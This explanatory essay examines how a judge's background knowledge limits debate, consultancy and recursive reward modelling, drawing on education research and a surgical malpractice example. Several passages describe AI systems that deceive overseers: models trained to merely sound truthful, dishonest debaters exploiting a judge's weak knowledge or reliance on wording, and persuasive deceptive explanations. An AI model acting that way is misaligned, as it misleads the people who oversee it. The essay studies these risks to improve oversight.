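# How a judge's background knowledge limits debate and other scalable oversight protocols

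## Background: the judge, the protocols and what prior knowledge does

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that know more, or can do more, than their supervisors. The problem arises because developers train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and mark the better one, and training then makes answers of that kind more likely. This works as long as the people can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the aim as supervision that stays reliable after models reach broadly human-level performance, including when a model has knowledge its supervisors lack or acts to mislead them.

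The problem already occurs in ordinary work. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, gives the example of people who rate a model's code but cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if raters cannot separate true answers from false ones, training rewards whatever looks true to them and produces a model that merely sounds truthful. This can happen without anyone intending it. Irving and Askell (2019) note in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that a system trained on human ratings might have no notion of truth apart from the answers people rate best.

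Researchers have therefore proposed protocols, sets of rules under which AI systems help a judge. The judge is the person or weaker AI model that decides which answer is right. We don't yet know how much the judge has to know beforehand. Judges below some minimum may fail whatever help they get, or a good protocol may be able to break a hard question into parts that almost anyone can settle. A protocol might also teach the judge the missing knowledge. Education researchers have spent decades on the related problem of what people with little background can learn from an explanation.

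### One malpractice case under three protocols

Irving and Askell give the example of deciding whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice, which may require detailed knowledge of both medicine and law. If a surgeon removing a gallbladder cuts the main bile duct by mistake, a court would ask, roughly, whether the surgeon's care fell below that of a competent surgeon and whether the lapse caused the harm. In what follows, the judge is a layperson overseeing an AI system, not the courtroom judge.

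In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes this as a zero-sum game. Both systems see the question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks the system that gave the most true, useful information, and training rewards the winner. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as something to test in each setting.

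Suppose system A answers that the injury was malpractice and system B answers that it was not. The judge must already understand the question, but can easily get it wrong. When Irving and Askell tried an informal debate on a question in theoretical computer science, the lay judge picked the liar because they had misunderstood the question. The honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding and so never corrected it.

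A first argues that the surgeon cut a duct before identifying it. To follow this, the judge has to know that the gallbladder's duct joins the main bile duct, that a surgeon can mistake one for the other, and that the surgeon should cut only the gallbladder's duct. B replies that this injury also happens to careful surgeons and that inflammation hid the anatomy. Both statements may be true, and the judge has to see that they are about whether the surgeon met the standard of care, since nobody disputes that the surgeon cut the wrong duct. A answers that a surgeon who cannot identify the ducts has safer options, such as an X-ray of the ducts or a switch to open surgery, and that the hospital file records neither.

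The exchange continues until one side thinks no further statement would change the judge's mind. By then the dispute may have narrowed to a leaf claim, a small claim at the end of the chain that the judge settles directly, such as whether the file records an X-ray. A layperson can check that, but reaching a verdict is harder because the judge must still understand why a missing X-ray counts against the surgeon.

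In consultancy, a single AI system, the consultant, argues for one answer without an opponent, and the judge may question it. Michael and colleagues introduced a version in which the experimenters assign the consultant the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise, and the judge decides when to stop. They meant it as a worst case of training on human feedback. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a consultancy judge.

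In the surgical case, a consultant arguing for the surgeon could truthfully say that bile duct injury is a recognised complication, that the patient signed a form listing it, and that the surgeon repaired the damage at once. No other system will bring up the X-ray, so the judge has to think to ask what careful surgeons do when they cannot see the ducts. The judge will not easily think of this question without already suspecting that there is a standard procedure.

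Recursive reward modelling divides the work of evaluation between a person and AI agents trained earlier. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) starts with ordinary reward modelling, in which a person's feedback trains a reward model to score outputs as the person would, and those scores train an AI agent. For harder tasks, the person repeats the procedure with help from the agents already trained. The person trains agent A₁ on a simple task, then uses its help to evaluate and train A₂, and each later agent Aₖ is evaluated with help from Aₖ₋₁. The help may consist of summaries, background information or answers to sub-problems.

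The scheme assumes that evaluating a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues concede that this fails for yes-or-no questions, where checking the answer can be as hard as finding it, but they think it holds if the person also asks for an explanation. The malpractice question is a yes-or-no question, so the judge should ask for a reasoned opinion. One assistant could then summarise the hospital file, another could find the surgical guidelines, and a third could check that the court decisions cited in the opinion support its points. The judge has to understand each task well enough to train the assistant that does it, for example by telling a faithful summary from a careless one.

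The judge also has to know which small tasks need checking. A layperson who doesn't know that causation matters in law will not order a check on it, so training will give no incentive to get that part of the opinion right. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose the breakdown into tasks and another criticise it for omissions. They leave open whether an assistant's mistakes grow as later agents build on them.

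### What a judge can lack

A judge has only an information gap if he or she lacks access to a text or fact but could understand it once shown. For example, a lay judge has only this kind of gap if reading the complete hospital file is enough to reach the right verdict. Many of the best-known debate experiments create an information gap. Michael and colleagues asked questions about science fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judges could not, apart from short quotations that the debaters chose to reveal. Because the stories were fiction, prior knowledge was nearly useless. In 91% of the debates, judges began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

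A layperson who reads the whole file and still cannot say what the surgeon should have done has a knowledge gap, because they lack the concepts needed to understand what they read. A verified quotation closes an information gap but may not help with a knowledge gap, so debate's success when the judge cannot read the story is weak evidence that it would help with malpractice. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) criticise the earlier experiments on similar grounds (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots). They added tasks in mathematics, science and logic in which the judge sees everything the debaters see but is less able. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the weaker judge also sees the whole problem and the proposed answer.

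*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to the surgical case. It asked non-experts to judge debates on ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of life's usual molecules). The debaters had an advantage because they were a more capable AI model and the judges were outside their own field, not because the debaters could read a hidden text.

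Reasoning skill is also separate from factual knowledge. The National Research Council's *How People Learn* (2000), a survey of research on learning, describes a comparison of historians with gifted high school students. On a factual test about the American Revolution, several students outscored several of the historians, many of whom specialised in other periods or regions and knew only a third of the answers. Both groups then worked through contradictory historical documents. The historians, including those who specialised in medieval or Asian history, looked for corroboration and proposed alternative explanations, while most of the students had no systematic way to sort out competing claims. A debate judge also has to sort out competing claims, but the historians had trained on historical documents for years, and the comparison does not show whether their skill would transfer to a field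 such as surgery. Irving and Askell hope that the ability to evaluate arguments might transfer between fields where expertise does not, and present this as a question for experiments.

### Working memory, schemas and expertise

A debater cannot close a judge's knowledge gap just by reciting the missing facts, because working memory, the part of memory that holds information while a person uses it, is limited. *The Magical Mystery Four*, a 2010 review by the psychologist Nelson Cowan, puts its capacity at three to five meaningful items in young adults. What counts as one item depends on the person. A fluent reader of English takes in the word "characteristics" as a single unit, while a beginner has to assemble it from many separate marks. Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas (2019), who give this example in *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design*, argue that the limits of working memory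 apply to new information but effectively disappear for schemas, the psychologists' term for organised bodies of knowledge, when a person recalls them from long-term memory.

In a classic chess experiment that the National Research Council recounts, a master, a good player below master level and a novice looked at a position from a real game for five seconds and then tried to rebuild it. On the first attempt, the master placed 16 pieces correctly, the good player 8 and the novice 4. When the experimenters arranged the pieces at random, each player placed only two or three correctly.

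Later work has qualified that last result. *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) pooled 28 samples from chess, music, programming and other fields, and found that experts keep some advantage even on scrambled material. The correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41, or 0.29 after adjusting for weak results that were probably never published. Sala and Gobet attribute the advantage to the many small patterns that experts also know, some of which appear by chance in a random arrangement.

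Experts notice different things from novices and can hold more in mind. When asked to sort physics problems by how they would solve them, experts group problems that depend on the conservation of energy, while novices group problems that have a ramp in the picture. Without a suitable schema, people may also fail to see that something makes no sense. The National Research Council cites a study that asked schoolchildren how old a ship's captain is if the ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats. More than three-quarters tried to work out a number.

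A surgeon sees "unclear anatomy, no X-ray, duct cut" as one familiar situation. The lay judge has to remember two ducts, the effect of inflammation, the purpose of the X-ray and the legal standard, and then follow B's reply. Carro and colleagues limited each debater to 100 words a turn to keep human judges attentive, but a word limit is a poor measure of how hard a turn is to follow. Sweller and colleagues consider measures of complexity that ignore the reader's knowledge "largely useless". However, the chess experiments tested memory for pieces, and applying their results to weighing arguments is an inference they did not test.

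### Sandwiching: tests with a known answer

Researchers want oversight for questions that nobody can answer independently, but nobody can tell whether a judge has answered such questions correctly. Irving and Askell therefore propose starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judge does not. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra developed the idea in 2021 and called it sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of ordinary people and that of experts. The non-experts work with the model under the protocol being tested, without consulting the experts or their writings. The experts assess how well the non-experts did only at the end. In the surgical case, laypeople and an AI system would reach a verdict, and a panel of surgeons and lawyers would then mark it.

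Bowman and colleagues ran an early version of sandwiching with an answer key in place of the experts and ordinary chat in place of a protocol. They used 100 specialised exam questions, which mostly test for a knowledge gap, and 100 questions about stories of some 5,000 words with a five-minute limit, which come closer to testing for an information gap. People using the model scored about 10 percentage points above the model alone and up to 36 points above their own unaided results. These figures come from only four people per task. The researchers had hired five for each but excluded one because that person did far better unaided than the other four (84% against 57% on the exam questions, 89% against 49% on the stories) and also beat the model. The exclusion is justified because sandwiching requires participants who do worse than the model unaided, but it also shows how much the abilities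 of "non-experts" can vary.

Checking a judge's final answer against an answer key shows whether the judge was right, but not what the protocol contributed. Carro and colleagues therefore had each judge choose an answer and state their confidence before and after reading the debate. The first answer records the judge's prior belief, which differs from prior knowledge because it may be wrong.

### Learning from an explanation and judging one

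Most education studies assume an honest teacher. For example, a researcher comparing two ways of explaining algebra makes sure both are correct, then measures what students can remember or solve. A debate judge instead reads two explanations that cannot both be right and must decide which is false.

The difference affects how far the advice carries over. Sweller and colleagues report very strong evidence that novices benefit from studying worked examples, which are full solutions, instead of solving the problems themselves. Worked examples help by reducing the load on working memory. This doesn't depend on the solution being correct, so a clearly laid out wrong solution would presumably also be easier to absorb.

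Errors of this sort already occur in AI tutoring. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examines AI feedback on statistics exams and distinguishes two kinds of error. Students can easily spot some slips, such as marking down "0.30 Euro" where the key had "30 cents", but convincingly worded wrong explanations teach them false concepts without anyone noticing. The paper predicts that this harms learning but does not measure the harm.

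*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) did measure belief, in an experiment on news headlines. 1,192 people rated true and false headlines before and after reading an AI's verdicts, some of which came with an explanation. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, wrote the explanations by completing sentences that began "This is false because" or "This is true because", regardless of whether the headline was true. The deceptive explanations convinced people more than the honest ones. The result does not transfer directly to debate, because headlines are short and no opponent replied, but it clearly shows that explanations can make people's beliefs less accurate.

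We can learn from education research which judges are able to follow an argument. Judges who follow it may check it against the problem, though they may still miss the flaw. The others have to defer, accepting the argument because of who made it or how it sounds. AISI notes that people gauge an expert's trustworthiness from tone, confidence and crispness, sometimes without any expertise of their own. Training that rewards an AI system for convincing a judge who defers will reward a confident tone, along with anything else that convinces the judge.

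## The view that judges need a minimum of knowledge

A judge who knows too little about a subject may be unable to use any of the help a protocol offers, because the help comes as text and readers need some knowledge of a subject to understand text about it. If the lay judge in the surgical case doesn't understand A's argument about the ducts, the judge won't understand B's reply either. The judge still has to pick a winner, but can only do so by deferring to one of the systems, and might have done better without any debate.

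### Debate as an amplifier

Irving and Askell make a similar argument about judges' ability in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, where they compare debate to an amplifier. A strong judge can follow arguments they could never have thought of, and can check whether those arguments are consistent with each other and with known facts. Honest debaters can also help a judge who can check facts but doesn't know where to look. A weak judge may accept misleading evidence and ignore explanations of what is wrong with it, in which case a debater's best strategy is to exploit that weakness. If this is right, debate works only for judges above some threshold of ability.

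Majority voting shows how such a threshold can arise. Irving and Askell mention Condorcet's jury theorem on majority votes when they ask whether teams of judges would do better than individuals. Suppose eleven people independently answer a two-choice question, each with probability p of being right. The majority is right if at least six of them are, and the probability of exactly k right answers is C(11, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹¹⁻ᵏ, where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of eleven.

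| Number of right answers | If each person is right 60% of the time | If each person is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 22.07% | 14.71% |
| 7 | 23.65% | 7.01% |
| 8 | 17.74% | 2.34% |
| 9 | 8.87% | 0.52% |
| 10 | 2.66% | 0.07% |
| 11 | 0.36% | 0.00% |
| Majority right | 75.35% | 24.65% |

The majority vote is more accurate than the individual voters when each is right 60% of the time, and less accurate when each is right 40% of the time. With 101 people instead of eleven, the majority would be right about 98% of the time in the better group and about 2% in the worse one. The threshold is 50%, and adding people widens the gap between groups above and below it.

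The calculation assumes that people make mistakes independently, but judges who lack the same concept will often make the same mistake. For example, eleven laypeople might all assume that a patient who signed a consent form cannot claim negligence, and a vote among them would be little better than asking one. Debate also differs from a vote because the debaters can learn what convinces a particular judge.

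Irving and Askell say in a footnote that their threshold model is "only intuition". The region between clear success and clear failure could be very large. The threshold could also vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall below it on many. They don't know whether people in general are above the threshold. If people turn out to judge only some topics well, Irving and Askell would stop AI systems from claiming to answer questions on the others.

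Their threshold is also for ability, which they say "is not the same as knowledge". They point to evidence that expert political forecasters may do worse than non-experts. Someone could accept their claims about weak judges and still think that a careful reasoner with no medical knowledge would judge the surgical case well. The only knowledge they clearly require is something to check the debate against. If two debaters have seen a coin land and the judge has not, their arguments cannot help the judge decide who is right. Showing that judges need more knowledge than this requires evidence that people cannot follow arguments on a subject they know too little about. That evidence comes mostly from research on reading and learning.

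### How readers fail without the right knowledge

In 1972 the psychologists John Bransford and Marcia Johnson published experiments on passages that make little sense without context. One passage, reproduced in Psychology Rocks' *Bransford and Johnson (1972)*, begins, "The procedure is actually quite simple. First you arrange things into different groups." It describes washing clothes but never names the activity. Participants learned the topic before reading the passage, after reading it, or not at all. Brod (2021) recounts in *Toward an understanding of when prior knowledge helps or hinders learning* that those who knew the topic beforehand understood and remembered far more.

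A judge could likewise know every word of a debater's statement and still not understand what it is about. But the participants in this experiment all knew how to wash clothes and needed only a few words to remind them, whereas a lay judge who has never learned how surgeons tell one duct from another has no such knowledge to recall. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that there are judges whom no explanation could help.

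Recht and Leslie (1988) studied readers who actually lacked the knowledge. They divided 64 junior high school students into four equal groups by reading ability (good or poor) and knowledge of baseball (high or low). Each student silently read an account of half an inning, then re-enacted it by moving figures and retold it aloud. After an unrelated task, the students summarised the game and sorted sentences from the passage by importance. Students who knew more about baseball did better on every measure, and the advantage did not depend on how well they read. The reading researcher Timothy Shanahan writes on Shanahan on Literacy that knowledge of baseball contributed more to comprehension than reading ability did.

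This suggests that people who recruit judges cannot just look for good readers. However, *Some context on context* (2020), an essay on the reading scientist Mark Seidenberg's website, warns that this is a small study that many people know only second-hand. With 16 students in each group, Recht and Leslie could easily have missed a modest difference between good and poor readers in how much knowledge helped. They also compared only two levels of knowledge, so their results cannot show whether there is a threshold between them.

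Lack of knowledge doesn't always show as confusion. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (Chi, Feltovich and Glaser, 1981), eight experts and eight novices were each asked to sort 24 textbook problems by how they would solve them, without using pencil and paper. The experts, who were advanced doctoral students, sorted the problems by the physical law that solves them. The novices, undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics, sorted them by objects such as ramps.

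The experts took 18 minutes on their first sort and the novices took 12. The experts made 8.4 categories on average and the novices 8.6, and both groups closely repeated their first sort when they sorted the problems again. But the two groups shared only five of the 20 distinct categories. All eight novices put one pair of problems together because both involved rotating objects, and seven of them paired two others because both had blocks on a slope.

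Chi and colleagues then wrote 20 new problems in which they varied the objects and the underlying law separately. One novice grouped two of them under conservation of energy because of their wording, although solving them mainly requires conservation of momentum. A dishonest debater could exploit this habit of sorting by wording. If B keeps calling the bile duct injury a "recognised complication", a lay judge may treat the case as bad luck and stop asking whether the surgeon was careful.

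The second set of problems also gives some reason to think that improvement is gradual, without a sharp threshold, though the evidence is only individual cases. A fourth-year physics student used the laws to sort the problems but then split the force problems by the objects in them. A graduate student disagreed with the researchers' classification on four problems, and a professor on one.

### The knowledge-threshold study

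To find a threshold, researchers need many people spread across the whole range of knowledge. *How Much Knowledge Is Too Little?* (O'Reilly, Wang and Sabatini, 2019) analysed results from 3,534 high school students who took a test of background knowledge about ecology and then a reading test on the same topic.

The Association for Psychological Science's *A Lack of Background Knowledge Can Hinder Reading Comprehension* reports that the students came from 37 American schools. For the knowledge test, they identified which of 44 words were related to ecosystems, then answered multiple-choice questions about facts. Next they read several texts and answered 34 questions that required them to summarise, to recognise opinions and incorrect information, and to reason from what they had read. Debate judges also have to recognise incorrect information, although no debater was trying to mislead the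 students.

An ordinary linear regression fits a single straight line to the data. Broken-line regression fits two lines that meet, and looks for the meeting point that fits the data best. If c is the knowledge score at the meeting point and a is the comprehension score there, then:

- below c, comprehension = a + β₁ × (knowledge − c);
- above c, comprehension = a + β₂ × (knowledge − c).

The lines met at a knowledge score of about 33.5, or 59% correct. The slope was 0.18 below that point and 0.81 above it, so the same difference in knowledge went with a difference in comprehension 4.5 times as large above the threshold as below it.

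If knowledge causes this pattern, briefing a judge may help very little until the judge reaches the threshold. Learning three facts about bile ducts might help a nurse follow the debate much better but hardly help a layperson. The result means that the least knowledgeable students understood only a little less than students just under the threshold, not that students below the threshold understood nothing.

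Knowledge may not be the cause, since nobody randomly assigned students to know more or less ecology. Students who know more ecology may also read better or try harder. O'Reilly and colleagues partly addressed this by showing that students' knowledge of a different topic could not fully explain the pattern.

Guessing could also make the lower line look flat, even if a little real knowledge helped everyone equally. Someone who guesses at every word on a list of related and unrelated words will get about half of them right, so a score of 59% may not be far above chance. Differences among the lowest scorers would then be partly luck, and luck on one test doesn't predict comprehension on another. The steep upper line doesn't have this problem, so the study's evidence that knowledge matters for students who have some is stronger than its evidence that knowledge hardly matters for students who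 have little.

Some words were much better than others at predicting whether a student would be above or below the threshold. Students who recognised "ecosystems", "habitat" and "species" as relevant were more likely to be above it, while recognising "bioremediation", "densities" or "fauna" was less informative. *Concept Words Key to Comprehension* (Sparks, 2019) reports that knowledge of the most common subject words was enough to identify most of the students who would score poorly. O'Reilly and colleagues could also identify the useful words automatically with text-analysis software.

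Something similar might work as a quick test for judges. Before the surgical debate, a judge could mark the words on a list that relate to bile duct surgery or negligence. But knowing these words is a sign of wider knowledge. A student who knows "habitat" has probably met it in many lessons, and teaching a judge the word would not replace those lessons. O'Reilly suggests giving background material, such as knowledge maps (diagrams of how concepts relate), to students below the threshold. He and his colleagues did not test whether this moves anyone above it.

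*Training for Coherence Formation When Learning From Text and Picture* (2019) tested a form of help, which was training learners to combine a text and a picture into one coherent understanding. The training had no overall benefit. On the recall test, it helped learners who had enough prior knowledge, but had no effect on the others or even made them do worse. This is closer to the claim that some judges cannot be helped, because the less knowledgeable learners failed to benefit from the help itself. But the study tested only one kind of training, and other help might have suited them better.

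An early failure to understand may do more harm in a debate, because each turn replies to the one before. In *The effects of the topic-specific and topic-general prior knowledge on learning* (2025), 59 undergraduates read two complementary texts. Their prior knowledge of the specific topic was linked to how much they learned from the second text, and how much they learned from the first accounted for at least some of that link. In the surgical debate, a judge who misses why the X-ray matters will probably also miss why B's point about inflammation is a reply to it.

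### Why final scores and gains give different pictures

If people need knowledge to learn, those who know most at the start might be expected to learn most. In *Domain-specific prior knowledge and learning*, Simonsmeier, Flaig and colleagues (2021) tested this with a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies, using 8,776 effect sizes from 493 studies with about 126,000 participants. Most of the effect sizes describe how closely knowledge before a period of learning predicts knowledge after it. The average correlation was 0.53, which is high for this kind of research.

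Simonsmeier and colleagues argue that many researchers, including some of themselves, had misread such correlations as evidence that knowledge helps people learn. A student who starts ahead can finish ahead without learning more than anyone else, or without learning anything. To measure learning, researchers have to look at the gain. A student who starts with a high score has less room to improve, so researchers often use the normalised gain:

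normalised gain = (final score − first score) / (maximum score − first score)

Suppose three students score 20, 40 and 60 out of 100 before a course and 40, 55 and 70 after it. Their first scores predict their final scores perfectly. But each student has gained a quarter of the points that were still available, so the first scores do not predict the normalised gains. Normalised gain has its own bias, because a student who goes from 0% to 50% has the same normalised gain as one who goes from 80% to 90%, despite having gained five times as many points.

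Only 697 of the effect sizes, from 69 studies, related prior knowledge to normalised gains. Their average was −0.059, not statistically distinguishable from zero. The 95% prediction interval, the range in which a new study's result should fall 95% of the time, was wide, running from −0.688 to 0.621. The most knowledgeable people learned much more than everyone else in some settings and much less in others.

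This refutes the general claim that people who know little always learn little, so it would be a mistake to exclude a judge from a protocol that teaches just because of a low starting score. But it doesn't show that the same judge can follow a debate. A verdict depends on what the judge understands when giving it, which a final score reflects better than a gain does. A layperson might learn more from the surgical debate than a nurse does and still know too little to decide it.

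The evidence that knowledge has a causal effect also comes from final scores. In nine randomised trials, researchers gave some participants extra knowledge before everyone took the same lesson. The average correlation between receiving this knowledge and the final score was 0.39. None of the studies of gains was a randomised trial, so the near-zero average for gains does not show what would happen if researchers gave a judge more knowledge.

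A threshold could help explain the near-zero average. Simonsmeier and colleagues point out that teachers generally teach fractions only to children who already understand whole numbers. Once children know enough about whole numbers, further differences, such as calculating slightly faster, may not affect how well they learn fractions. A study of such a class would then find that prior knowledge hardly predicts learning, even though the children could not have learned fractions without it.

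Simonsmeier and colleagues expect knowledge to matter most below the threshold and little above it, whereas O'Reilly and colleagues found the reverse in their ecology study. However, the hypothesis concerns learning gains, while the ecology study measured comprehension. Both may also describe parts of one curve. A little knowledge might be useless until a reader can connect it, more might then help a great deal, and beyond some point the reader might have all the knowledge the text requires. The ecology results would then reflect the lower bend in this curve, and the fractions example the upper one. Nobody has yet tested this on debate judges, although Carro and colleagues' finding that debate corrected human judges but not weaker AI models would fit a lower bend.

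The correlation between prior knowledge and learning gains also depended on the kind of instruction. It was 0.22 when the instruction included written material and −0.19 when it did not, though the second figure was not reliably different from zero. Learners with more knowledge also gained relatively more from demanding instruction than from tasks such as memorising facts or practising routine problems. This fits other evidence that close guidance helps novices more than experts. A debate transcript is written and demanding, so a judge's background may matter more there than the overall average suggests. These comparisons were exploratory, and Simonsmeier and colleagues know of no theory that predicted the result for written material.

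### When knowledge helps

Brod, a psychologist commenting on the meta-analysis, is not surprised by the wide spread of results. He argues that prior knowledge helps reliably only if the learner recalls it during the task, it is relevant to the task, and it agrees with the new information. Simonsmeier and colleagues could measure how much people knew, but not whether they used that knowledge or how well it agreed with the lesson.

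The washing-clothes passage illustrates the need to recall relevant knowledge. In the surgical case, a judge may know from driving that an accident does not prove the driver was careless, and that the question is what a careful driver would have done. The same reasoning applies to the surgeon, but the judge may not think of it until a debater draws the comparison. Such a judge seems to fall below the minimum despite already knowing the necessary idea, and one sentence might be enough to help.

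Brod illustrates why relevance matters with an experiment in which football experts studied lists of animal names that were also the names of football teams. The experts later falsely remembered more animals that had not been on the lists than non-experts did. Their knowledge of football was correct, but it caused these errors by bringing other team names to mind. A judge who knows a lot about hospital billing could similarly focus on an odd entry in the patient's file that is irrelevant to the surgeon's care.

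Brod illustrates agreement with facts about whales. People can easily add the fact that whales live in the Arctic Ocean to what they already know. Learning that killer whales belong to the dolphin family requires a finer distinction, and someone who thinks of whales as fish has to reorganise the whole category to learn that they are mammals. Likewise, a judge who believes that every surgical injury is somebody's fault has to change that belief before B's argument can make sense, whereas a judge with no opinion only has to add something new.

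Even knowledge of a neighbouring topic may not help people much in learning a new one. *The prior knowledge paradox* (2025) describes a randomised experiment by Zachary Buchin and Neil Mulligan. Over three days, participants studied three of four topics in either historical geology or sensation and perception. They then read texts on all four topics in both fields. Participants learned no more about the topic left out of their training than about topics in the field they had never studied, although the material in the familiar field felt easier.

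Hendrick (2025), in *How Much Does Prior Knowledge Really Matter for Learning?*, objects that three days of study give a learner only recent exposure, while real expertise takes months or years. This is a fair objection to drawing conclusions about experts from the experiment. It applies less to AI oversight, where a few days is a realistic training time for a judge. Going by the experiment, three days studying heart surgery and anaesthesia might do little to prepare a judge for a dispute about bile ducts.

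## The view that structure can replace the judge's knowledge

A protocol could keep the hard parts of a question away from the judge instead of teaching the judge to understand them. The AI systems would split the question into smaller claims, and keep splitting those until they reached leaf claims that almost anyone could check. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman, first author of the sandwiching study, describes the hope that every answer we rely on ends at a point where the human "fully understood why that answer is correct". If this works, the judge needs only enough knowledge to check the leaf claims, and the debaters can keep dividing until the claims suit the judge they have.

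### Why one line of argument can be enough

Irving and colleagues explain the idea with the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a move by AlphaZero, a program that plays far better than people do, is good. But two copies of AlphaZero can play the game out from that move, and then the novice only has to count the score. Whether the move was good depends on every game that could have followed, but one game between two strong players is still good evidence, because either player would have played a better move if there was one.

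"AI Safety via Debate" applies the same reasoning to arguments. Suppose A recommends a holiday in Alaska and B recommends Bali. A points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and B replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Neither debater lists everything that matters, such as the beaches or the weather. A debater only has to refute one of the opponent's points to win, and a debater who drops an argument for a new one loses. The debate therefore follows a single path through a huge tree of possible arguments, and the judge only has to understand that path.

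This fails if B attacks a true statement and overlooks a false one, because the judge then never hears about the mistake.

### The complexity argument

Irving and colleagues make the comparison precise using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. They replace the human judge with an algorithm, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube.

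- If H answers the question q alone, it can solve the problems in the class P.
- If an AI system proposes a solution x and H checks it, they can solve the problems in NP. An example is finding a round trip that visits every town on a map exactly once, which may be very hard to find but is easy to check.
- If A proposes x and B may reply with any objection y, A can win when there is an x such that H accepts it for every y. In symbols, this is ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y).
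- Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns, and simulating a physical process for an exponential number of steps. So in theory a weak judge can supervise systems that solve far harder problems than the judge could check alone.

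Irving and colleagues present their PSPACE theorem as an analogy for debate with a human judge, and it leaves out much of what that judge would need. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. It also lets a mathematician choose a judge, H, for each problem in PSPACE, and that judge can already contain the rules for checking the last statement. Someone recruiting a layperson to judge a malpractice debate can't build in the relevant rules this way, so the theorem doesn't show that a judge who lacks them could decide the debate correctly.

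### Ten rounds to one disputed step

Suppose A gives an argument of 1,024 steps and B thinks it contains an error. A states what the argument has established by step 512, and B says which half is wrong. They repeat this with that half, and each round halves the number of steps in dispute, so after ten rounds they disagree about a single step. An argument of about a million steps would take twenty rounds.

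Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a debate about how many prime numbers there are between 1 and 1,024. The correct count is 172, but debater A says it is 173.

| Round | Numbers in dispute | A's count of primes | True count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 to 1,024 | 173 | 172 |
| 1 | 513 to 1,024 | 76 | 75 |
| 2 | 513 to 768 | 39 | 38 |
| 3 | 641 to 768 | 21 | 20 |
| 4 | 641 to 704 | 12 | 11 |
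| 5 | 641 to 672 | 7 | 6 |
| 6 | 657 to 672 | 3 | 2 |
| 7 | 665 to 672 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 665 to 668 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 667 to 668 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 667 | 1 | 0 |

The judge never counts the primes. In each round, the judge checks that A's counts for the two halves add up to A's previous count, so the extra prime must be in one of the halves. By the end, A has to claim that 667 is prime, and B can show that it is 23 × 29. The judge needs to know what a prime is and how to add and multiply.

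Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, asked how little of a debate a judge has to read. In one of their protocols, debater A writes down the result of every step in a computation and debater B points to one step that is wrong. The judge reads B's pointer, then checks that step against its two inputs. For a computation of m steps, the judge reads log₂(m) + 3 bits, which is 13 for 1,024 steps and about 43 for a trillion. They also prove that if the answer depends on every bit of an n-bit input, the judge must read at least about log₂(n) bits, or around 20 for a million-bit input.

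These numbers are small, but reading a bit is much easier than judging a claim about surgery. Most of the 13 bits only specify where the judge should look, and the judge already knows the rule for checking whichever step B picks. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also assume debaters with unlimited computing power and leave open how many human value judgments a debate would need. Their result shows that the judge needs to read very little, which would help a busy expert at least as much as a layperson.

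### What the judge must know along the way

The prime debate is unusually easy to follow because A makes the same kind of claim in every round. In a malpractice argument of 1,024 steps, A might summarize the first 512 by saying that the surgeon had not identified the gallbladder's duct. The judge would have to know what counts as identifying a duct. Otherwise A could use "identified" to mean "saw" in the first half and "confirmed with an X-ray" in the second, and each half would look sound by itself. A summary may also omit a qualification that a later step depends on.

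Irving and colleagues worry about a similar problem. They imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. It ends with a dispute about whether a "free functor" is unique. Both debaters agree that it is the "left adjoint" of a "forgetful functor", and that forgetful functors and left adjoints are unique. A judge who knows none of these terms can still see that the conclusion follows. But Irving and colleagues expect the example to leave readers uneasy, because nobody knows how well people check statements full of words they don't understand, or whether a debater could hide a flaw in one.

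The same method might work for part of the surgical case. A layperson who accepts that a competent surgeon identifies the duct before cutting, and that this surgeon did not, can conclude that this surgeon fell below the standard. If B disputes the first claim, the debaters might settle it with a passage from a surgical guideline, which the judge can read. But if they disagree about whether a photograph shows enough inflammation to hide the duct, they may have no smaller claim to argue about. A surgeon recognises the answer from experience with many gallbladders, which a layperson lacks.

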